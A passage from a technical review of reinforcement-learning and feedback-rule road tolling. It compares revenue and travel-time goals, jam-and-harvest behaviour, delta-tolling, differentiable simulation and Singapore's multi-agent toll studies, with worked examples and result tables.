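| LBJ | Revenue | $4,718 | 1,396 | 987 | 0.49 |
| LBJ | Travel time | $254 | 642 | 541 | 0.25 |
| MoPac | Revenue | $18,740 | 9,618 | 3,102 | 0.32 |
| MoPac | Travel time | $655 | 4,022 | 1,199 | 0.11 |
| Two entrances | Revenue | $498 | 222 | 159 | 0.32 |
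| Two entrances | Travel time | $271 | 191 | 128 | 0.22 |
| One entrance | Revenue | $11,890 | 2,934 | 1,166 | 0.34 |
| One entrance | Travel time | $11,706 | 2,894 | 1,166 | 0.34 |

The revenue policy more than doubled the time vehicles spent on each of the two Texas roads. Dividing the extra revenue by the extra time gives $5.92 per vehicle-hour on LBJ and $3.23 on MoPac. Drivers in the simulation valued an hour at $10 to $30, so even if the operator returned all the extra revenue to them, it would not make up for the time they lost.

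The MoPac comparison probably understates the loss. High-revenue tolls left more vehicles still on the road when the three simulated hours ended, and the total omits the rest of their trips. This is a scope error of the kind that Pan and colleagues describe. For the 2020 journal version, Pandey and colleagues lengthened the simulation so that every vehicle finished its trip.

The two goals nearly coincide on the single-entrance road, where the revenue policy used only 1.4% more vehicle-hours than the travel-time policy. The free lanes there jam early at any toll. After that, the operator earns the most by charging the highest toll that still fills the express lane, and a full express lane also keeps total travel time low. On the two-entrance road, Pandey and colleagues found that random tolls that earned a lot also tended to keep travel times low, but the best revenue policy still used 16%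 more vehicle-hours than the best travel-time policy.

Other models also contain cases without a conflict. In a study published by Georgia DOT, the state's transport department, many pricing strategies reached the minimum total delay on a network with two alternatives, so an operator could choose among them to suit its own aims. In *Designing High-Occupancy Toll Lanes* (2024), the revenue-maximising toll was in some hours lower than the toll that minimised travel time, so maximising revenue does not always mean charging too much.

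In theory, a revenue-maximising operator has a reason to avoid queues on the tolled road. In the bottleneck model of Jalota and colleagues, the toll that raises the most revenue varies over the rush hour so that no queue forms, because the operator can collect as a toll what drivers would otherwise lose by waiting. *Highway Managed Lane Usage and Tolling for Mixed Traffic Flows* (2024) cites a similar result for express lanes, in which the most profitable toll is the highest one that keeps the lane full without a queue. In jam-and-harvest, however, the queue is in the free lanes, and the operator profits from it because drivers will pay more to avoid it.

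### A simple rule does almost as well

Pandey and colleagues compared their agents with a feedback rule that involves no learning:

next toll = current toll + P · (N − N*)

Here N is the number of vehicles in the stretch of express lane that the toll point controls, P is a price step in dollars per vehicle, and N* is the target for N, set as a fraction η of the number of vehicles in the lane at capacity. A lane with a capacity of 2,200 vehicles an hour at 55 mph has 40 vehicles per mile at capacity, so the target for a three-mile lane with η = 1 is 120. If the detectors count 150 vehicles and P is one cent, the toll rises by 30 cents. With η = 0.5, the target is 60 and the toll rises by 90 cents.

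They tried many combinations of η and P and kept the best one for each goal. The table compares average revenue, and the number after the ± sign is the standard deviation between runs.

| Road | Agent | Feedback rule | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBJ | $4,718 ± 256 | $4,308 ± 276 | 9.5% |
| MoPac | $18,740 ± 62 | $18,545 ± 133 | 1.1% |
| Two entrances | $498 ± 5 | $489 ± 0 | 1.8% |
| One entrance | $11,890 ± 4 | $11,882 ± 8 | 0.1% |

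The agent reduced travel time most on the two-entrance road, by 10.4%. It saved 3% on LBJ and about 0.1% on the other two.

The headline gain of 9.5% amounts to $411, on a road where revenue typically varies by more than $250 from run to run. If revenue is normally distributed, a single run of the feedback rule would beat a single run of the agent about one time in seven. The agent's revenue varies because the agent draws its tolls partly at random, while the rule's revenue varies because each run starts from a random toll. An operator could reduce both sources of variation by always charging the agent's average toll and by choosing a sensible starting toll for the rule.

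In the journal version, Pandey and colleagues ran each method 20 times and found all four revenue gains statistically significant. They also concluded that the feedback rule, which takes far less computing, is a good approximation of what the agents learn.

The rule also reproduces jam-and-harvest. A low η makes the toll high from the start, which sends drivers into the free lanes, and this setting earned the most revenue. On MoPac, the rule tuned for revenue led to 9,600 vehicle-hours and a JAH₂ of 0.32, nearly the same as the agent's figures. The behaviour therefore comes from the goal of maximising revenue, so replacing the agent with a simpler method would not remove it.

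The versions of the study report very different gains in revenue. The conference manuscript of August 2019 reports gains of 8% to 2,406%. The top figure comes from the single-entrance road, where Pandey and colleagues reported $12,000 for the agent and $479 for the feedback rule. In the September version, which reports a search over the rule's settings, the same kind of rule earned $11,882 on that road. The 2,406% gain therefore reflects the earlier rule's poor settings and is almost no evidence of the value of learning. The gains on the two Texas roads also shrank in the September version, from 25% to 9.5% on LBJ and from 378% to 1.1% on MoPac.

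The journal version reports a revenue gain of up to 8.5%. It uses a stronger feedback rule, which also responds to how long the count has been off target and how fast it is changing, and it adds a newer learning algorithm. Its abstract gives the largest reduction in travel time as 8.4%, but its results show about 10% on the two-entrance road. A University of Texas report from August 2020 has the journal's 8.5% on its cover page, but its text is the September 2019 version, which has 9.5%. In both the September 2019 and journal versions, learning adds at most about a tenth to revenue, and often less than 2%.

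### Changing the reward

If the goal causes the problem, one remedy is to change the goal. Pandey and colleagues first tried a weighted reward on LBJ:

r = λ · revenue − travel time

The weight λ is in hours per dollar, so 1/λ is the revenue the operator would give up to save one vehicle-hour. They tested λ = 0.1325 and λ = 0.175, which value an hour at $7.55 and $5.71. (The paper describes the exchange the wrong way round, as 7.55 hours for a dollar.)

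The two weights look similar but favour opposite policies. The table applies them to the two LBJ policies from the earlier comparison.

| LBJ policy | Score at λ = 0.1325 | Score at λ = 0.175 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on revenue | −771 | −570 |
| Trained on travel time | −608 | −597 |

The travel-time policy scores higher than the revenue policy at the lower weight, but not at the higher one. The trained agents were also sensitive to the weight. With the lower weight, they settled on tolls that kept travel times short but brought in little revenue. With the higher weight, their results were spread widely between the two extremes, and they missed some good compromises.

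Pandey and colleagues chose these weights to find compromises between the two goals. They note that with weights outside this range, the best policy is the same as for revenue alone or travel time alone. Drivers in the simulation valued their time at $10 an hour or more, which corresponds to a λ of 0.1 or less. A city that valued drivers' time as highly as the drivers do would therefore just minimise travel time.

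The second remedy keeps revenue as the reward but penalises severe jams. The agent lost $3,000 at the end of any episode in which JAH₁ had exceeded 700 vehicles. After 200 rounds of training, 7 of 10 runs produced tolls that met the limit, and the best revenue was $2,800. Some randomly generated tolls met the limit and earned more, so the agents had not found the best policy.

The penalty must also be large enough to make jamming the free lanes unprofitable. The original revenue policy earned $4,718 on LBJ. A $3,000 penalty would reduce that to $1,718, which is less than the $2,800 available within the limit. A $1,500 penalty would leave $3,218, so jamming the free lanes would still earn more. Constrained optimisation, which adjusts the weight of a penalty during training, could avoid the need to guess the right size, but Pandey and colleagues left it to future work.

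Learning from such a penalty is hard because it arrives late. An episode on LBJ involves about a hundred tolls, one at each of four toll points every five minutes for two hours. Suppose JAH₁ passes 700 after 40 minutes because of tolls set in the previous ten. Each toll's score includes all later rewards, so the $3,000 counts equally against the tolls that caused the jam, harmless tolls at the start, and tolls an hour later that could not have prevented it. The second neural network, which predicts the reward still to come, can't fully correct for this because the detectors show only current traffic, not whether the gap was too large earlier. The penalty is also all or nothing, so an agent that cuts the gap from 950 vehicles to 750 gets no credit.

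Even a perfect solution to this problem would not guarantee short travel times. In one run with random tolls on LBJ, JAH₁ was 452 and vehicles spent 1,019 hours on the road. In another, JAH₁ was 721, but vehicles spent only 823 hours on the road. A limit of 700 on JAH₁ would allow the slower run and rule out the faster one. JAH₁ measures a gap between two groups of lanes, so an agent can also narrow that gap by letting the express lane become jammed too.

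### Limits that operators already face

Operators usually have to follow rules whatever their goal. Pandey and colleagues list four common ones.

| Common rule | How the study handles it |
|---|---|
| A longer trip costs more than a shorter one from the same entrance | Drivers who stay in the express lane pay again at later toll points |
| The express lane stays above a minimum speed | The study measures violations but allows them |
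| The toll changes only gradually | The study leaves this rule out |
| The toll has a floor and a ceiling | The program clips tolls to between $0.10 and $4.00 |

None of these rules applies to the free lanes, so they affect jam-and-harvest only indirectly. A ceiling helps only if it is low enough that drivers keep using the express lane before the peak. The $4 ceiling on the simulated LBJ was too high. Even a driver who values time at $30 an hour will pay $4 only if it saves at least eight minutes, so the agent could still keep the express lane almost empty until the free lanes had jammed. Real ceilings can also be flexible. Toll policy in the Dallas–Fort Worth region sets a "soft" cap that operators may exceed temporarily when conditions in the express lanes deteriorate.

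Contracts often limit how fast tolls can change, and *Optimal dynamic tolls for managed lanes* includes such limits in its method, along with a required level of service. Regulation may also set a minimum time between changes, which Göçmen and colleagues give as five minutes for LBJ. These rules would make it hard for an agent to raise the toll from $3 to $100 before a peak, but they would restrict the agent much less under a $4 ceiling. If the toll can rise by 50 cents every five minutes, it can go from $1 to $4 in half an hour, and an agent that expects the peak can start raising it earlier.

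Federal law imposes the minimum speed rule on carpool lanes that sell access to other drivers. Where the speed limit is 50 mph or more, traffic in these lanes must average at least 45 mph for 90% of the time in weekday peak hours, measured over 180 days. But an operator can meet this standard and still jam the free lanes, because it is selling an uncongested express lane. In the simulations, the revenue policies let vehicle density exceed the level for the minimum speed in only 1.6% of road stretches and time steps on LBJ and 1.3% on MoPac. A rule against jam-and-harvest would also have to cover speeds or delays in the free lanes.

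Such a rule could go in the contract between the city or state and the operator. Miller (2026) warns in *Against Jam and Harvest* that omitting a single clause can leave a contract open to the strategy, and that some of these contracts run for 99 years.

### When drivers choose differently

All of these results depend on how the simulated drivers behave. To test this, Pandey and colleagues ran the revenue policy trained on LBJ, without further training, under changed conditions and compared it with agents trained from scratch for each condition.

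With two new demand patterns and a new distribution of values of time, the old policy's revenue stayed within 5 to 12% of the newly trained agents' revenue. For the new values of time, it was slightly higher than theirs after 100 rounds of training. Under one of the demand patterns, the old policy's revenue varied widely from run to run because small changes in the toll had large effects.

Changing the driver-choice model reduced the policy's revenue far more, to only 40% of the maximum. In the original model, each driver compares the toll and travel time of several routes and always takes the one with the lowest combined cost. In the new one, a logit model, each driver compares two routes and is more likely, but not certain, to take the one with the lower cost. If the express lane is worth ten cents more than its toll to a group of drivers, the original model assigns all of them to it, while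 a logit model might assign 60%.

The original model also has only five values of time, so demand falls in large steps. An agent can learn to charge just below the price at which a whole group would leave. Real drivers are unlikely to have such sharp limits, and a toll tuned to those limits could lose much of its advantage. Pandey and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they find that the two models divide traffic very differently, and they recommend fitting the choice model to data before training. Neither model is a safe default, as the paper also cites research showing that a two-route logit model does not capture how varied drivers' actual lane choices are.

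In the journal version, Pandey and colleagues list the ability to transfer to new conditions as an advantage of learning over the feedback rule, but they did not run the feedback rule through the same tests. The rule reacts to the number of vehicles in the express lane and contains no model of drivers, so it might cope with a change in their behaviour at least as well as the agent.

An operator could also continue training on the real road. The journal version reports that agents for LBJ and MoPac found good tolls after fewer than 200 simulated rush hours, which it equates to fewer than 200 weekdays of real data. If training took 200 weekdays, drivers would spend 40 weeks paying tolls that the agent was still experimenting with.

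## Delta-tolling: a simple rule and what learning adds

On the Texas corridors, a feedback rule with no learning did almost as well as the trained agents. Delta-tolling is a similar rule for a whole road network. It sets each road's toll in proportion to the delay there, without forecasting demand or modelling traffic. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to tune the rule's settings, which shows how much learning adds when the agent can't set the tolls directly.

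### The toll formula

Sharon, Levin and colleagues (2017), in *Network-wide adaptive tolling for connected and automated vehicles*, update the toll on each road with

new τ = R · β · (ℓ − ℓ₀) + (1 − R) · τ

where τ is the current toll, ℓ the latest measured travel time and ℓ₀ the travel time when the road is empty. The parameter β converts delay into money. The parameter R, between 0 and 1, controls how far the toll moves towards β times the delay at each update.

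Suppose drivers value time at $15 an hour, or 25 cents a minute, and β is four times that, or $1 per minute of delay. R is 0.5 and the toll starts at zero.

| Step | Delay | β × delay | New toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 3 minutes | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | 1 minute | $1.00 | $1.50 |

The toll falls in the third step, but only halfway to $1. Smoothing can even raise the toll while the delay shrinks. If the delay in the third step had been 2.5 minutes, the toll would have risen to $2.25.

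### When the rule equals the marginal-cost toll

The factor of four comes from a formula that planners use for travel time, named after the US Bureau of Public Roads:

ℓ(f) = ℓ₀ · (1 + A · (f / c)^B)

Here f is the flow, c the road's capacity, and A and B are usually 0.15 and 4. The marginal-cost toll is the flow times the slope of travel time:

f · ℓ′(f) = B · ℓ₀ · A · (f / c)^B = B · (ℓ − ℓ₀)

So the right toll is exactly B times the delay, and setting β = B produces it. For example, a road that takes ten minutes when empty takes 11.5 minutes at capacity. One more driver then delays the others by a total of 4 × 1.5 = 6 minutes, and the toll is $1.50. The authority doesn't need to know the flow or the capacity. If a crash closes a lane, the delay rises and the toll rises with it.

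*Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks* (Sharon, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) gives this proof for the case in which A and B are the same on every road. The first paper on the rule, *Delta-Tolling* (Sharon, Hanna and colleagues, 2016), also assumes that traffic barely changes between when a driver picks a route and when they drive it.

The rule charges for delay even when traffic didn't cause it. A driver who waits at a red light on an empty street holds up nobody but still pays for the wait. Snow slows every car however few there are, so the authority has to raise ℓ₀ in bad weather or drivers will pay for delay caused by the snow.

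Queues are another exception. In the bottleneck model of Jalota and colleagues, the toll that minimises total costs replaces every minute of waiting with an equivalent charge, leaving no queue. Delta-tolling can't do that, because it charges nothing once the delay is gone. In that model, a driver's wait and toll together must equal the original wait, so if the toll is always four times the wait, one fifth of the original wait remains.

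### Simulated gains over no tolls

Sharon and colleagues tested the rule on the road networks of Sioux Falls, with 76 one-way links, and downtown Austin, with 1,247. They used two traffic models, one based on the delay formula and the other the cell transmission model, which represents queues and spillback. In the cell transmission model, 28,835 drivers cross Sioux Falls over three hours and 62,836 cross Austin over two. Each driver has a value of time drawn from the distribution of US incomes and, at every junction, picks the cheapest route again based on current tolls and travel times. The table shows average travel time in minutes.

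| Network and model | No tolls | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls, delay formula | 20.74 | 20.09 | 19.98 | 19.95 | 19.96 |
| Austin, delay formula | 21.92 | 21.81 | 21.79 | 21.78 | 21.79 |
| Sioux Falls, queues | 24.74 | 20.28 | 20.08 | 19.92 | 20.26 |
| Austin, queues | 20.67 | 16.06 | 15.64 | 15.82 | 17.39 |

With the delay formula, β = 4 gives the lowest possible average travel time, as proved, but that is only 3.8% lower than with no tolls in Sioux Falls and 0.6% lower in Austin. In the queue model, the best settings cut travel time by 19.5% and 24.3%. The conference paper reports these cuts as 24% and 32% because Sharon and colleagues divided the time saved by the new travel time instead of the old one. Tolls help more in the queue model because a full road blocks the roads behind it, so diverting a few cars can prevent a long chain of delays.

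All of these drivers respond to tolls, but none changes destination, leaves at another time or takes a bus, so the gains come entirely from better routes.

The 2016 paper used a more detailed simulator that moves each car separately through small grids of nine junctions. Its results show how the choice of reward would affect an agent that tuned β. The table gives averages over 50 random grids, in which a typical driver values a second at about one cent.

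| β | Travel time | Cost of time and tolls per driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tolls) | 69.9 seconds | 70.0 cents |
| 8 | 51.4 seconds | 63.5 cents |
| 80 | 49.5 seconds | 76.6 cents |

An agent rewarded for short travel times would choose β = 80, which leaves drivers worse off than they would be without tolls unless the authority returns the toll revenue to them. But β = 8 delivers nine tenths of the time saving and leaves drivers better off even if they get nothing back.

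The same paper compared delta-tolling with tolls calculated from a standard planning model that was given the demand. On a small test network where 30% of cars were heading to one exit and 70% to the other, the calculated tolls raised average travel time from 34.3 to 37.7 seconds, while delta-tolling lowered it to 33.1. The planning model did not account for how cars on different roads get in each other's way at junctions. Delta-tolling does not need to model this interference, because it bases tolls on the delay that occurs.

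### Lag and oscillation

The rule reacts to delays that have already happened, so it can overshoot. In the two-road example from the first section, the second road takes x hours when a share x of drivers uses it. The exponent B is 1 there, so β = 1 and the target toll is x hours. Suppose drivers settle on their routes each day and the authority updates the toll overnight.

| Day | Toll if R = 1 | Average time | Toll if R = 0.5 | Average time |
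|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0.75 hours |
| 3 | 0 | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0.75 hours |

With R = 1, everyone uses the second road on one day and nobody does on the next, so the tolls achieve nothing. With R = 0.5, the toll reaches its best value on the second day and stays there.

Smoothing the toll isn't enough if drivers also rely on old information. In the example that Sharon and colleagues use to motivate R, drivers choose a road based on the previous step's travel times. Whenever everyone has just used the second road, its reported time is an hour, the same as the other road's, so any toll makes everyone switch, however small R is. In the city simulations, drivers set off at different times and reconsider at every junction, so traffic shifts more gradually.

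Sharon and colleagues proved that, for the delay formula with steady demand, traffic is at its best pattern if the tolls stop changing. They did not prove that the tolls will stop changing, but in their simulations with β = 4 the tolls did so within 27 steps. *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021) proves long-run convergence for a related scheme with random arrivals. *Distributed Dynamic Pricing of Multiscale Transportation Networks* (2019) proves that local feedback tolls can stabilise traffic near the optimum, and its simulations show that time delays affect such tolls differently from constant tolls.

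Measuring travel times also adds a lag. In the queue model, the program measures a road's travel time only when cars leave the road. If traffic stops completely, no cars leave, and the toll stays based on travel times from before the jam.

The choice of R matters more than the choice of β. In the queue model, tolls with R near 1 made traffic worse than no tolls, partly because the measured delay jumps whenever a traffic light turns red. With R near zero, the tolls had almost no effect. The best value was about 0.0001, and good values lay within a factor of about ten.

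This is very slow. The model's time steps last a few seconds. If tolls update every six seconds, there are 1,800 updates in three hours, and the toll on a road with constant delay would reach only 16% of β times the delay in that time. Once the delay ended, the toll would take more than 11 hours to halve. In these short runs, the toll therefore starts at zero and builds up over the rush hour, roughly equalling R · β times the sum of all delays so far. In a city that never reset its tolls, this R would average delays over most of a day, and the toll would hardly vary between rush hour and midnight. An authority would have to reset the tolls every morning or choose a different R.

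### Learning the settings for each road

A long arterial and a short side street probably need different settings. Mirzaei, Sharon and colleagues, in *Enhanced Delta-tolling* (2018), used policy-gradient learning to find them. The toll formula stays fixed, and the agent learns a separate R for each road, a separate β, or both, up to 2,494 settings in Austin.

Each learning step uses 60 simulated rush hours. In each one, the program randomly raises each road's parameter slightly, lowers it slightly or leaves it unchanged, and records the total travel time. For each road, it then compares the average travel times under the three options and moves the parameter in the better direction. Pandey and colleagues' agents randomised individual tolls and had to learn which toll caused which queue. This program keeps the settings constant throughout each rush hour, so it only has to learn which roads'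 settings affected total travel time.

The paper's main result is a reduction in travel time of up to 38% compared with plain delta-tolling. The average reduction over the whole training run was smaller, as the table shows.

| City | Learning β | Learning R | Learning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 2.0% | 18.9% | 19.2% |
| Austin | 1.3% | 17.1% | 13.8% |
| San Antonio | 1.9% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
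| All three | 1.7% | 12.6% | 11.2% |

A city that trained the method in an accurate simulator could start with the final policy. If it trained on its own streets instead, its results would be closer to the average over training. The totals in the paper imply that this training would take about 100 learning steps, or 6,000 rush hours, which is 23 years of weekday mornings. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that traffic patterns may change faster than the method can learn.

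Learning R alone works about as well as learning both parameters, which makes sense if tolls in these short runs depend mainly on the product R · β. In that case, learning β alone should also work, given enough time. Mirzaei and colleagues suspect that their method estimates the effect of changing R more accurately than the effect of changing β.

### What a narrow rule prevents

If R stays between 0 and 1 and β is positive, a toll that starts at zero can never exceed β times the longest delay so far. An engineer can check this limit on paper, whereas tolls set by a neural network have no comparable guaranteed limit except a price ceiling. Delta-tolling may still need a ceiling, since a serious crash can cause a very long delay. Sharon and colleagues capped tolls at 25 cents in their small grids, and removing the cap left drivers up to 5% worse off.

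The formula also rules out the original form of jam-and-harvest, in which the Texas agents earned more by charging up to $4 for a nearly empty express lane. Under delta-tolling, the toll on a lane without delay is either zero or falling towards zero, whatever parameters the agent learns.

An agent could still exploit a badly designed reward. A road with no delay brings in no revenue, so an agent that tuned β and R for revenue would have a reason to leave some congestion in place. A reward that counted delay only on tolled roads would still ignore delay on the others. Mirzaei and colleagues avoided both problems by tolling every road and minimising total travel time across the network.

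They also started training from β = 4 and R = 0.0001, which were known to work, and changed the parameters in small steps. These starting values resemble the trusted base policy of Laidlaw and colleagues, but training had no penalty for moving away from them. After a hundred small steps, the settings could be far from the ones the authority had approved. Limiting each parameter to a fixed range would prevent that.

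### Differentiating through the simulator

When demand is known, an authority may not need trial and error to set tolls. Seo (2026), in *End-to-end differentiable network traffic simulation with dynamic route choice*, built a simulator from operations whose derivatives a computer can calculate automatically. After each simulated rush hour, the program works backwards through the calculation to find how total travel time would respond to a small change in each toll. This takes about 0.6 seconds regardless of the number of tolls.

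Route choice is the difficult part. If every driver takes the cheapest route, raising a toll slightly usually changes nobody's route, so the slope is zero and the program learns nothing. Seo instead used a logit model, in which a slightly higher toll diverts a slightly larger share of drivers.

The test used a simplified map of the Chicago region with 2,557 road links and 1,165,433 vehicles. The program set 15,320 tolls, one for each of 383 congested links in each of 40 five-minute periods. Total travel time fell by 54.5%, from 1,120,100 to 509,743 vehicle-hours, or from 58 to 26 minutes per vehicle. The average toll was about $2 per link. Most of the improvement came within 40 minutes of computing.

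Seo also tried a method that treats the simulator as a black box. It changes all the tolls at random, runs the simulation twice, and uses the difference in results to estimate which way to adjust the tolls. With the same computing time, it reached 757,566 vehicle-hours, a 32% reduction. It charged similar tolls on every link, because it is hard to tell from two runs which of the 15,320 toll changes helped. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty whenever it learns only from a total score.

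The objective includes the time vehicles spend waiting to enter the network. Without that term, the program could have improved its score by keeping cars from entering, much as the merging agent did by stopping on the ramp.

The 54.5% can't be compared directly with delta-tolling's 20 to 24%, because the Chicago network was far more congested and Seo did not test delta-tolling or flat tolls on it. The tolls also follow a timetable for one demand pattern, in which traffic rises by half for the middle third of the period and drivers can change only their routes. The timetable would charge the same tolls on a day with different demand, and the paper doesn't measure how well they would work.

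### How much a flat toll loses

Jalota and colleagues prove a limit on how much more revenue varying tolls can raise than a flat toll. In their bottleneck model, drivers can change their departure time or take public transport. The highest revenue from a flat toll is always at least half the highest revenue from a varying toll, and at least two thirds under many realistic conditions.

A simplified example shows where the half comes from. Suppose driving is worth $10 more than the train to each traveller, so nobody will pay a toll above $10. With no toll 10,000 people drive, at $10 only 6,000 do, and the number falls in a straight line in between. The revenue from a varying toll can't exceed the area under that line, which is $10 × 8,000 = $80,000. A flat $5 toll leaves 8,000 people driving and raises $40,000, exactly half that limit. A flat $10 toll raises $60,000.

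The guarantee also holds when demand and road capacity vary unpredictably. A single toll chosen in advance still raises, on average, at least half as much as one that adapts to each day's conditions. This is a demanding comparison, because adapting to conditions is supposed to be a learning agent's main advantage.

The guarantee for travellers' costs, however, depends on the quality of public transport. If some people would use public transport even without a toll, the flat toll that maximises revenue leads to at most twice the minimum total cost. If public transport is much worse than driving, there is no upper limit, because the operator can charge drivers with no good alternative far more than is needed to clear the queue. The problem is again the goal of maximising revenue, so it would remain under a varying toll set to maximise revenue.

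The model has a single bottleneck and no choice of route, so it leaves out the source of delta-tolling's gains. Sharon and colleagues give an example in which no flat toll works. They add a second destination to the two-road network. The first road takes an hour to reach the original destination but half an hour to reach the new one. The best toll on the second road is worth 0.25 hours when most drivers are going to the new destination and 0.5 hours when most are going to the original one. Charging 0.5 hours when everyone is going to the new destination empties the second road, and the average travel time is half an hour, the same as with no toll. With β = 1, delta-tolling's equilibrium is the best toll in both cases.

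### What a learning agent has to beat

A learning agent should be compared with the best flat tolls and with delta-tolling. All three should be tuned with equal care and tested on the same network, with demand that was not used to train or tune any of them.

On a single bridge, learning may add little to a flat toll. In the Bay Bridge model of Jalota and colleagues, even a perfect agent could cut travellers' costs by at most a fifth under realistic conditions, compared with the flat toll that raises the most revenue, and by almost nothing under conditions that match today's toll. The revenue agent trained on LBJ did badly when the drivers' choice model changed, so an authority would be taking a large risk for little benefit.

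Learning has more room to improve tolls in city networks, where a timetable computed with Seo's method is a useful benchmark. If an agent does much worse than the timetable on the demand pattern both were built for, it has not learned to price the network well. The agent's advantage should appear on days when demand differs from the forecast, because the timetable can't respond. Delta-tolling can also respond on those days, so the agent has to outperform delta-tolling by enough to justify using tolls that nobody can check by hand.

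## Tolls on every road of a city: Singapore, Hangzhou, Manhattan and Porto

In delta-tolling, a formula sets the tolls and an agent can only tune the formula's settings. Three connected studies let agents set prices directly across a city network. *DyETC* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2018) modelled the electronic tolls of central Singapore. *Dynamic Electronic Toll Collection via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Chen and An, 2019) extended that work to the whole island with a method called MARL-eGCN. *CTRL* (Wang, Jin and Zheng, 2022) introduced a system that prices competing routes together, and compared it with delta-tolling and MARL-eGCN on streets from Hangzhou, Manhattan and Porto.

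| | Chen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent observes | Vehicles on each road, by destination | Vehicles on each road, by destination | Delay on each road of a route |
| Agent sets | A toll for each road | A toll for each road | A price for each route |
| Limits on the price | 0 to 6 Singapore dollars | 0 to 6 Singapore dollars | 0 to 10 units |
| Prices change every | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
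| Reward | Vehicles that arrive | Vehicles that arrive | Distance that vehicles travel |
| Largest network | 40 roads | 124 roads | 200 roads |

### A policy that stays within the toll range

Singapore has charged drivers at electronic gantries since 1998. The rates vary over the day, but when Chen and colleagues wrote, the schedule was the same every weekday. They argued that on a morning with unusually light traffic, a toll set for an average day deters drivers from using a road that has room for them. They also objected that the rates moved in steps of 50 cents, so the best toll might fall between two steps. Their agent can charge any amount up to $6, roughly the highest toll in the real system.

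The Texas agents drew each toll from a bell curve, and the program clipped any draw outside the limits, which can interfere with learning. If the average toll is $5.50 and the standard deviation is $1, about 31% of draws exceed a $6 ceiling. Drivers pay $6 each time, but a learning rule that scores the original draws treats $6.10 and $7.20 as different actions. If charging $6 works well, the rule keeps raising the average, even after it has passed the ceiling and further increases no longer change what drivers pay.

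Chen and colleagues drew tolls from a beta distribution instead, which produces only numbers between 0 and 1. Multiplying the draw x by $6 gives the toll, so no toll can fall outside the range. The probability of drawing x is proportional to

x^(λ − 1) · (1 − x)^(ξ − 1)

and the average toll is $6 · λ / (λ + ξ). Making λ and ξ larger in the same proportion keeps the average but reduces the randomness.

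Suppose λ is 2 and ξ is 4, so the average toll is $2. The agent draws $3, and the rest of the morning goes better than expected. The learning rule then makes $3 more likely by raising λ and lowering ξ. With an advantage of 1 and a step size of 0.1, λ rises to about 2.06 and ξ falls to about 3.98, and the average toll becomes $2.05. In the real agent, λ and ξ depend on the vehicle counts, and training adjusts the weights on those counts.

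On an invented network of 14 roads, the beta policy learned useful tolls, while a bell-curve policy with clipping did not. Both the beta distribution and clipping limit the price but not the traffic.

On the network of central Singapore, Chen and colleagues report about 8% more arrivals than with the next-best method, a fixed toll proportional to average demand. They also report 14.6% less total travel time than with delta-tolling.

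The paper doesn't give the settings it used for delta-tolling. The value of R that worked best in the earlier simulations, about 0.0001, suited updates every few seconds. With only six toll periods in the rush hour, that value would leave tolls at less than a thousandth of their target, so a fair test needs a much larger R.

The travel demand is also a rough guess, because Singapore does not publish where drivers start and finish their trips. Chen and colleagues assumed about 0.17 vehicles per resident and sent 40% of each zone's vehicles to the central region.

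### Arrivals as a reward

Chen and colleagues rewarded the agent for the number of cars that arrived in each period, which seems a natural measure of traffic flow because cars in a queue aren't arriving. They weighted all periods equally, so the agent's total score is the number of cars that arrive before the episode ends, regardless of when. If every car still arrives before the end, a policy that makes them all twenty minutes late gets the same score as one that doesn't.

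This reward also favours short trips. Suppose ten minutes of the rush hour remain, and a junction can let through either 100 cars that are five minutes from their destinations or 100 cars that are twenty minutes away. Letting the first group through adds 100 to the score, while letting the second group through adds nothing. Towards the end of the rush hour, an agent could therefore raise its score by using tolls to keep long-distance drivers out of the way of those on shorter trips.

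Multiplying each arrival by the time left in the episode would remove both problems. If tolls don't affect when cars enter the network, then

time on the road = sum of (end − entry) over all cars − sum of (end − arrival) over cars that arrive

and the first sum is fixed. The second sum is the weighted count of arrivals, so maximising it minimises the time that cars spend on the road before the episode ends. Qiu and colleagues moved partly in this direction by making a reward worth 10% less for each period of delay.

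Chen and colleagues found that their method also reduced total travel time, but they don't say whether they retrained the agent for that goal. The result therefore doesn't show that rewarding arrivals is harmless.

A further problem lies in how both Singapore simulators calculate arrivals. The number of vehicles leaving a road in one toll period is

vehicles on the road × length of the period / travel time on the road

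The formula works only when the period is shorter than the travel time. At the 30 km/h that Chen and colleagues assume for free-flowing traffic, 19 of the 40 roads take less time to drive than the ten-minute period. On the shortest, which is 3.3 km long, the formula makes about 150 vehicles leave for every 100 on the road. With the two-hour periods of Qiu and colleagues, it would make twelve times as many vehicles leave a ten-minute road as are on it. Neither paper mentions a cap on departures, and without one the programs would reward agents for the arrival of vehicles that don't exist.

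### Dividing Singapore among agents

Qiu and colleagues divided the island into 33 zones joined by 124 roads. A single agent would have to set 124 tolls based on about 4,000 numbers, the counts of vehicles on each road by destination. They instead split the island into four parts and trained one agent for each.

The agents also use a graph neural network, which combines the counts on each road with those on connecting roads before the policy uses them. A toll can then respond to a queue that has formed nearby but hasn't yet reached the tolled road. The graph neural network has two layers, so information can travel across two junctions.

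On the full island, MARL-eGCN produced 8.4% more arrivals than the algorithm of Chen and colleagues and needed a quarter as many training episodes. Removing the graph network reduced arrivals by about 2%. In central Singapore, dividing the roads between two agents gave about the same result as using one agent with the graph network. On the full island, arrivals peaked with eight agents and fell when Qiu and colleagues added more.

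The 8.4% and the earlier 8% cannot be added to give learning a 16% advantage over fixed tolls, because the networks and toll periods differ and Qiu and colleagues compared only learning methods. They report no travel times and no results for fixed tolls, delta-tolling or a city without tolls, so the older algorithm may not have beaten a fixed toll on the larger network.

### Distance as a reward

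Wang and colleagues objected to using arrivals as the reward for another reason, the difficulty of credit assignment. Few cars may pass through a road with a well-chosen toll because the road before it is jammed, and a bad toll may look successful because neighbouring roads keep traffic moving. They wanted a reward that could be measured on each road and would add up to the citywide goal, so they chose the distance that vehicles travel.

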